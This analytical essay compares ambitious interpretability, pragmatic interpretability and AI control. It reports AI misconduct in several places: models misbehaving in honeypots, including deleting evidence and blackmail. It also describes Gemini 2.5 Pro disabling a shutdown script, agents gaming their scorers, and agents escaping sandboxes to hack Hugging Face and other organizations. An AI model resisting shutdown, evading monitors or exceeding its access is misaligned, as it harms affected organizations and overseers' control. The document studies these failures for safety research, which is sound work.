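Mean ablation is a more lenient test than causal scrubbing because an average value is less likely to disturb the network than a value from an unrelated piece of code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

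#### What the circuits do

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to where the string must end.

Another circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding code, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the nesting stays the same, so the researchers predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment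 before the list. Dense models of similar ability, which have no limit on the number of nonzero weights, also failed on long lists.

This is the best evidence in the paper for Gao's view. The researchers used a mechanism to predict failures on new inputs, and one of those predictions also held for a different kind of network. The circuit gave the researchers the idea of testing long lists, but an ordinary behavioural test is enough to confirm that long lists cause trouble.

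The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, then spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They found the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set, harder to separate into parts with clear meanings.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao compares these circuits with one published in 2022 for indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at home when Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. The 2022 researchers froze components at their average over sentences written for the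 task, which can preserve information that all those sentences share, while OpenAI averaged over the whole training set.

The comparison suggests a reduction of more than 200-fold, but much of that may have nothing to do with sparse weights, because the earlier researchers counted whole heads and studied a different model on a different task. Gao and colleagues got a fairer estimate of the effect of sparsity by applying their own pruning method to sparse and dense models that predicted code equally well. The sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections, which is still a large improvement.

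A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, largely because today's chips are much faster at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. The team has not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

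If nobody will deploy sparse models, we need to learn something from them about the models that people do deploy. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model with bridges, which translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's at each layer, and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could begin in one model, finish in the other, and still produce the dense model's predictions.

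Researchers have edited a concept in a sparse model and used a bridge to carry the edit to a dense model. In one pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel that records the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. Another edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits show that a bridge can carry a simple concept between models, but the dense model may still use a different circuit to reach its answer.

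To save computation, the team suggests training a bridged model on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Gao also hopes that a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Other groups are trying to split the weights of dense models into simple components, which would avoid having to train a sparse model.

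A follow-up gives some idea of how far even the sparse models are from full understanding. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many individual weights can be explained. They set nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models to zero, one at a time, and found the places in a text where each change affected the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of what those places had in common, and the researchers kept the best.

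To pass, a description had to apply to no more than half the text. Restoring the weight only where the description applied had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only in the rest of the text had to undo at most 25 per cent. The table gives the share of weights whose descriptions passed on the original text, and the share whose descriptions passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Original text | New text, reliably |
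|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and its advantage is much easier to see under the stricter test. But about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable description. Many of these weights barely affect the model, but even among weights in the sparse models with a large effect, only about a quarter passed. The test is also fairly undemanding, since a description only has to cover when a weight matters, not what it does.

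### Do practical methods have a ceiling?

A commenter under Gao's essay makes a separate argument for ambitious work, which is that many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and act on it, and such methods can only be useful up to a point. For example, a developer might train a model until a deception probe stops firing. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way that the probe misses, and the training rewards both outcomes equally. Keeping the probe out of training and using it only to choose between training methods should slow the problem down, but repeated choices will still tend to favour models that evade the probe.

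One commenter argues that ambitious interpretability could ultimately achieve more than practical methods, because developers who understand why a model deceives people can fix the cause. The commenter thinks it may also be harder for a model to evade, even if developers optimize against both equally hard. Another commenter raises the worst case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts and practical methods have nothing to detect.

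The point about incentives is sound, but it applies to any signal that developers act on, including one from a circuit. The claim that deeper understanding is harder to evade is plausible, but the commenter offers no experiment to support it. Encrypted thoughts would be a problem for reverse-engineering too, which is why ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. The limits of practical methods justify ambitious work only if that work can overcome them in time to matter, as the commenter believes it might.

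### Is full understanding attainable?

In the main reply to the essay, a commenter asks what Gao means by full understanding. If he means that a person could answer any question about a model, the commenter considers that impossible, because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold.

Perhaps the person could spend a long time on each question and study only the relevant parts of the model. The commenter replies that this has the same problem as proof, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

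Gao could also settle for heuristic arguments that fall short of proof but are much more robust than what practical methods offer. The commenter was once more optimistic about this but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice as well as in theory. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an attention head. The head then seems less important than it is, and so does its backup, which does little while the head is working. Negative heads lower the probability of answers that other parts of the network make more likely. One in GPT-2 small, for instance, does this to words that earlier layers are about to copy from the text. In both cases, researchers who study one part at a time can misunderstand what it does.

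Researchers have made some progress on these problems. They can find many backups by disabling the main head and checking which other parts become more important. They have also explained about 77 per cent of that negative head's effect, though this was one head in a small model.

The commenter also wonders why anyone would call this weaker goal ambitious rather than pragmatic. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a short forum post, suggests an answer. It proposes that researchers commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. Both kinds of researcher may use the same tools, but a pragmatic one can stop when a probe works well enough, while an ambitious one would go on to ask why it works.

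The reply makes a strong case against the final goal of full understanding, which Gao himself says might not be possible. Its case against the argument from by-products is much weaker. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long lists without understanding the rest of the network, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could use OpenAI's sparse model before anyone had fully explained it. The commenter likes most of the agendas that Gao describes and wants them in the overall portfolio, because they seem especially likely to give researchers new options and to apply to very different AI systems.

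An older by-product comes from the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits this discovery with improvements to state-space models, an alternative to transformers. These improvements made AI more capable but did not obviously make it safer.

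The reply is more of a problem for Gao's own justification, which rests on the size of the final payoff. Partial understanding is good for debugging, where finding one wrong assumption can be enough. It is much less useful for ruling out deceptive alignment, because the deception could depend on the part of the model nobody has explained.

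## The case for pragmatic interpretability

If researchers only ever understand models partially, they could choose problems for which partial understanding is enough. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to this view during 2025. That December, it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up full reverse-engineering as its goal.

The team now does what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It works on safety problems where researchers can measure success on today's models, and it uses whatever method works, trying the simplest first. Wiblin summarizes the change in Nanda's thinking as a move from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal".

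Some of the team's reasons are familiar, such as superposition, self-repair and the high cost of models designed to be interpretable. Others come from how people now use models. A current model may write pages of reasoning, choose each word partly at random and use outside tools, which is much harder to explain than a single pass through a network. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which drives most of their notable behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure, and the team is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

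### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence that it had taken payments from vendors it recommended. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80 per cent of the time it said that the scenario looked like a test.

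Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes good results hard to interpret, since the model may be behaving well only because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research, an outside organization that also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how researchers tried to make the model stop treating the honeypots as tests. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario", then subtracted its activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The difference is a steering vector, v, that roughly represents fiction as opposed to reality. While the model worked through each honeypot, they replaced its activations h with h − αv at every position in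 the text, where α sets the strength of the steering.

The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts like this one. They took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, choosing features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the honeypots, though most produced a rate of 5 per cent or less. Pushing the model along ten random features from the autoencoder produced no misbehaviour, so the effect probably wasn't due to disruption alone.

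Google DeepMind concludes that Anthropic's tests measured evaluation awareness, not alignment. Anthropic's results support only a weaker conclusion, especially when we include its other two sets of tests.

| Test | Model mentioned a test | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered (highest rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
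| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without it. The difference was largest for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic also steered a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training, which misbehaved more than the final one. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognize tests.

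The 8 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It represents about eight responses and is the highest of 14 results. The researchers had tuned the steering strengths to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or the vectors may have carried some information about ethics. Anthropic considers the second explanation unlikely because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out.

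#### Which tool deserves the credit?

Nanda's team emphasizes that sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better here than a steering vector made from one pair of prompts. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called the field's ambitious reverse-engineering basically useless for this problem.

However, Anthropic did not set out to compare the two kinds of vector, and it did not apply them at equal strength. It ran a second experiment in which another AI model tested Sonnet 4.5 over longer conversations. Two vectors stood out in that experiment for causing several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of them came from the sparse autoencoder.

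The autoencoder, the ambitious programme's best-known tool, also helped in a way that a steering vector could not. When the researchers compared versions of the model from different stages of training, they found that features for fake and fictional content were among those whose activity on the tests had grown most. This suggested that the model had become more aware of tests during training. The researchers might still have run the steering experiment without that clue.

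The problem persists. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind advises researchers to begin with a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. One such goal is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers cannot try out a method on future models, so they then choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal on today's models. For this goal, they might take a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test and try to remove the difference. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

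They should then start with the simplest methods, including ones that do not look inside the model. The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

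The researchers started by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. Nanda told Wiblin that it sometimes even guessed that the script was the real puzzle it was meant to solve. When the researchers added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the project without examining any activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade Research, a non-profit, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

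Researchers can also begin with curiosity and look for a proxy task later. The team recommends that they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for objective evidence that they have found something real. If they can't find any, they should usually try another approach or project.

In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders what it just wrote. The base model could reconsider too, but it was bad at judging when to. To test this explanation, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for the explanation, even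 to someone who distrusts interpretability tools.

The team prefers to explore in large, current models because small or artificial ones may have quirks that do not generalize. It does not reject work on toy models, but it wants a more convincing link to a real goal. Most of the evidence for proofs, mechanistic estimates and sparse transformers comes from the small or artificial models that the team is wary of.

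The Sonnet 4.5 work did not follow this recipe closely. Jack Lindsey, who led it, began by wondering what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often in tests. He thinks objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Here, optimizing for more blackmail would have ruined the measurement. Google DeepMind attributes his team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. This work is therefore better evidence for simple tools and realistic models than for choosing a proxy task in advance.

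### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team's enthusiasm for proxy tasks comes largely from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would make any activation interpretable. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations using only a few features at a time. New designs improved this score, but the team could not say how useful the improvements were. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of that year.

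Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more once they tried to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. But when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, the linear probes did better and needed little compute. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

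In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders at first seemed promising for other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, but that simpler methods could achieve similar results. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, the researchers repeatedly got a promising result, looked hard for a simple method to compare it with, and saw the advantage disappear. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

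Autoencoders proved much better at finding things that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that show whether a model knows anything about the person or thing it is asked about. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or say it didn't know when the question was easy. Autoencoders have also helped researchers uncover a model's hidden goal, and a closely related method revealed models planning ahead.

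The team recommends autoencoders for generating hypotheses. Once the concept is known, it recommends collecting examples and training a probe instead. Google DeepMind cut back its research on autoencoders because it thought the field was investing more in them than the results justified, not because it considered them useless.

This is convincing evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors. It is weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability as a whole, since a better way of decomposing networks might succeed where this one failed. The autoencoders' value for discovery also supports the ambitious programme. The team itself says that ambitious work has produced useful tools, and that its researchers' skill with model internals now gives them an advantage on practical problems.

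### What the team claims

The team claims that ambitious reverse-engineering is one bet among several, that researchers can be useful without it, and that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on, would probably do more good with a pragmatic approach. It does not say that ambitious work is useless or that everyone should stop doing it. The team is addressing people who share its goal of making AGI go well and who want their work to pay off within about ten years.

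It also wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven basic science, though its members disagree about how much. It accepts that this work may produce the most important discoveries, but it expects researchers to do too much of it because many of them find it the most appealing kind of research.

That argument depends on how researchers divide their time, which is hard to establish. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. The Google DeepMind team believes most of the field favours basic science but finds it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded. If few people work on full reverse-engineering, the team's argument gives them little reason to stop.

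The team also wants to judge ambitious work, like all other work, by whether it helps with measurable tasks. It would welcome a highly complex method from reverse-engineering if the method demonstrably worked. Ambitious researchers may find this standard harder to accept than the claim about the marginal researcher, since many of them expect a long period with little to show on such tasks before their work becomes useful.

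### Does aiming for impact prevent discoveries?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the team's statement that thinking about near-term impact steers people away from important science. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have chosen different problems.

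Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Another commenter agreed, saying they didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought partial measures could greatly reduce the risk. They thought a large conceptual breakthrough might reduce it further, or the people looking for one might waste a lot of time.

Shah also argued that methods such as AI control and monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. Ngo classed these methods as engineering and said he wanted more scientific work, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let us know in advance that a system was safe. Shah stood by his view and added that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science.

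Neither side offers much evidence about how often each kind of research succeeds. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples are little evidence of how many curious people spent their careers on ideas that failed. But even if most progress is incremental, a few unpredictable discoveries could account for much of its value.

The disagreement about knowing in advance matters more for the choice between research programmes. If developers must be confident that a system is safe before they deploy it, partial measures may never be enough, which is a strong reason to keep pursuing deeper understanding. Nanda expects developers to deploy powerful systems without that confidence, and in that case a measure that lowers the risk is worth having even if nobody can prove it works.

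### Do metrics crowd out understanding?

The 2026 post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* mainly criticizes the team's approach, and asks researchers to choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. It argues that working with a model's internals is harder and takes more resources, yet researchers who do it must compete on a metric with people who don't. The projects that survive would be those that improve the metric, whether or not they teach anyone about the model. Over time, researchers may stop asking what they have learned and look only at whether the metric improved.

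The post's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The descriptions may help with monitoring, but nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description. A description may also include content that the activations do not contain. The method could therefore score well on a safety task without giving researchers an explanation they can trust.

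The team partly answers this in its statement, where it says that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. Researchers might predict how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour, or what will happen if they remove a direction from its activations. For example, the team had earlier claimed that a single direction controls refusal, which implied that removing it would make a model answer harmful requests. The prediction was correct, and it probably would not have been if the explanation were wrong.

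This shows that measurement and understanding are compatible, but the post's worry about incentives remains. Some explanations take much longer than two weeks to produce a testable prediction, and researchers under pressure to show results will tend to avoid them. The team allows extensions and longer deadlines for some kinds of work, but these help only if researchers and their managers use them. The post does not identify any valuable project that the pragmatic approach has ended, so we do not know how serious the problem is.

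A sympathetic review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, raises a related risk, known as Goodhart's law. The harder researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely it is to stop tracking the goal it stands for. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they write something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

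Changes in the models themselves are harder to guard against. One commenter on the statement gave the example of prefilling, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well on current models, but the commenter expects more capable ones to detect the trick. Tests on today's models would then favour a method that fails when it is most needed. The commenter suggests building models that already have knowledge of prefilling and testing the method on those. In reply, a defender of the statement accepts this for narrow questions but prefers real models wherever they already show the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness.

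## The case for AI control and behavioural testing

Researchers at Google DeepMind read what Gemini wrote and changed its prompt, and so worked out why it resisted being shut down. Some critics think most safety problems are like this one, and conclude that the next person choosing a research area should pick something other than interpretability. The two main technical alternatives are AI control and black-box evaluation. AI control uses safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Black-box evaluation tests a model using only its inputs and outputs.

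### Why control needs less understanding

Under AI control, developers limit what a model can access, have people or other AI models review its actions, and stop it if something looks wrong. A bank does much the same when it requires two signatures on a large payment, a rule that protects it without anyone having to find out which clerks are honest.

Ambitious interpretability researchers hope to tell a deceptively aligned model from an honest one by examining its internals. Control researchers assume the model is hostile and ask whether the safeguards would still hold. This requires knowing the model's capabilities but not its goals. They can measure their progress on today's models by having a team try to defeat the safeguards.

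Control does not improve the model's aims, and it works only while the model cannot get around the safeguards. Tests of the safeguards may be too easy if the testers are less capable than the model, or if the model hides what it can do. Control may let people use powerful models more safely for a while, but they still need a more lasting solution.

### What the sceptics argue

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, published a long essay against almost every theory of how interpretability could reduce the risks from AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, argued in a comment on the essay that mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious success to be useful. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) called on the field to scale the work down and plan as if it will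 fail.

#### Arguments against full understanding

Segerie criticizes the idea of listing every feature in a network and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would help a murderer or to one that only recognizes weapons. He argues that danger comes from how ordinary abilities combine, so inspecting them one at a time will not reveal it.

Segerie also borrows an argument from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, that a deceptively aligned model may not be thinking about deception when researchers look. It may behave well because that is a good policy under supervision, and start planning something else only when it gets the chance. A factory cleaning robot likewise has no plan for a jungle. Hubinger described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two.

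Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so any explanation people could use would have to be far shorter. They suggest that if a paragraph could explain the model, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

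This is a good argument against explanations short enough for one person to hold in mind, but few researchers in ambitious interpretability expect those. Greenblatt estimated that a successful explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. ARC, which hopes to estimate rare failures without sampling, would accept an explanation as large as the network itself if an algorithm could use it.

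None of these arguments seriously weakens the case for the by-products. OpenAI, for example, did not need to understand the whole network to make its prediction about long lists.

#### Arguments against the by-products

Greenblatt's comment is a stronger objection to the value of the by-products. He defines very ambitious success as being able to explain about 90 per cent of what training put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. If researchers explained the whole model that well, they could build one that performed as if it had received 90 per cent of the original training compute. The best explanations in 2023 fell far short of this. One well-known study of neurons that detect curves recovered about half of the lost performance, which Greenblatt guessed was less than 10 per cent of what training had put there. If interpretability only becomes useful near the 90 per cent mark,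 partial progress is worth very little.

However, Greenblatt was talking about bottom-up work, which starts from neurons and circuits, and about hard questions such as whether a model is deceptively aligned. He thought that top-down methods, which look directly for high-level concepts, could be useful even if they succeeded much less. The steering vectors that Anthropic made from pairs of prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are top-down. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder is closer to bottom-up work, and it helped even though nobody understood close to 90 per cent of the model. This is a modest counterexample to the strongest form of Greenblatt's claim.

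Hendrycks and Hiscott base their case against the by-products on the field's record. In their article, published by AI Frontiers, they describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. Researchers later found that the maps barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.
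- A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers tried another dataset.
- Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for a single task. They worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their examples are fair warnings about trusting an explanation too soon, but saliency maps are not an attempt to reverse-engineer anything. The article also came out before the work on Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's sparse models. They recommend representation engineering instead, a top-down way of reading and changing patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack. They therefore still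 support studying a model's internals, but through a different kind of interpretability, one they have worked on themselves.

Segerie makes the broader argument that whatever someone wants to use interpretability for, there is probably a better way to do it. Researchers usually notice a phenomenon in a model's behaviour and explain it afterwards. For instance, simple tests had already shown that models suddenly learn to copy repeated text, and the discovery of induction heads only explained how. He also accuses interpretability researchers of judging their own work leniently. In 2023, without interpreting anything inside the models, other researchers found attacks that worked on the leading chatbots. He suspects that safety researchers would have been ecstatic if the same result had come from studying circuits.

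Segerie was right to compare interpretability with simpler methods, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders later supported the comparison. But Segerie's argument also relied on interpretability having no practical use in leading models, and Anthropic has since used it in a pre-release audit.

He adds that by-products can do harm, because a better understanding of networks helps people build more capable ones and a convincing diagram can make developers feel safer than they are. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that some of these objections apply to any technique for building aligned models. Such techniques can usually improve capabilities too, and a model under enough pressure may learn to get around any of them.

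#### Too many people?

Even if the by-products of interpretability research are valuable, an additional researcher might do more good elsewhere. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many people as other hackathons. He preferred work that would support regulation and work that attacks models to find their weaknesses, though he still thought some people should work on interpretability.

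These figures describe newcomers in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the field today. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, points out that a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. An argument can fall well short of that very demanding standard and still persuade one researcher to do something else. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses a more moderate position, that gathering evidence in a messy way currently yields more for the effort than stopping to develop theories. It calls this "wait and see", which makes sense for one person but depends on somebody else developing the theories.

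### Do behavioural tests stay informative?

The main reply to the sceptics is that behavioural tests become less informative as models improve, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025, the month of that model's release, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental training run during which evaluation awareness rose. If ordinary training has this effect, more training will tend to produce models that are harder to test.

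By 2026 OpenAI's agents were reasoning in detail about how the company would score them, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls metagaming. While working on a difficult cybersecurity test, some agents found the research paper that described the test and tried to deduce what the automated scorer would check. A good score from such an agent may show only that it understood the scorer.

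The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations' systems during testing in 2026. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and says that finding a model's most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult. But this may not be a failure of behavioural tests alone, since Anthropic's audits have also included interpretability, at least for Sonnet 4.5.

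It also does not show that the models were hiding anything. Anthropic has since added a test with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution, a situation that might lead a model to break the rules. Its earlier tests may simply have left this situation out. Behavioural tests can measure a problem once somebody thinks to look for it, but are much less reliable for problems nobody has imagined.

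#### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought reveals more than its final answer, and people can read it without examining activations. Segerie expected reading it to be far easier than interpretability. He thought a model at roughly human level could not plan a catastrophe without writing down some of its reasoning, and he gave about a 60 per cent probability to a set of hypotheses under which that reasoning would stay mostly readable. He wanted developers to do everything they could to keep it readable.

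So far, he has been largely right about its usefulness. The investigations of 2026 relied heavily on chains of thought, in which agents often described their rule-breaking openly. In August 2026 OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever Astra-class models use tools, but a month later it said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, control will lose one of its best sources of information, and the case for looking at activations will become stronger.

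### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

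OpenAI had several warnings before it stopped them, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
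| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were carrying it out (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

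#### Failures of containment and supervision

Most of what went wrong is the kind of failure control is meant to prevent. The sandbox let agents use a shared service that could reach the internet, and the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. When staff noticed trouble, they let the testing continue or restarted it too early.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that preliminary experiments suggest a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them with hindsight, after using the incident to improve the monitors for its own review. The outside investigators did not check the claims because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope (Greenblatt, 2026).

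OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. But instructions work only if the model follows them, so they would be little protection against a model trying to cause harm.

The incident is bad news for control in one respect, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and the agents still escaped by combining weaknesses that nobody knew about. To rely on a barrier, researchers also have to know what the model can do, and OpenAI underestimated its abilities. The response is to use several independent barriers, so that a single mistake matters less.

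Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler failure, an outside company's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three cases a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

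#### Failures of understanding

Better containment would probably have prevented most of the damage, but it would not explain why the models behaved this way. OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding some of the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and some earned rewards by doing so. The agents also became more likely to share information through channels they were not supposed to use. OpenAI discovered these trends only when it later reviewed the records.

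The tests made matters worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Even the agents' motive was easy to get wrong. Soon after the disclosure, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

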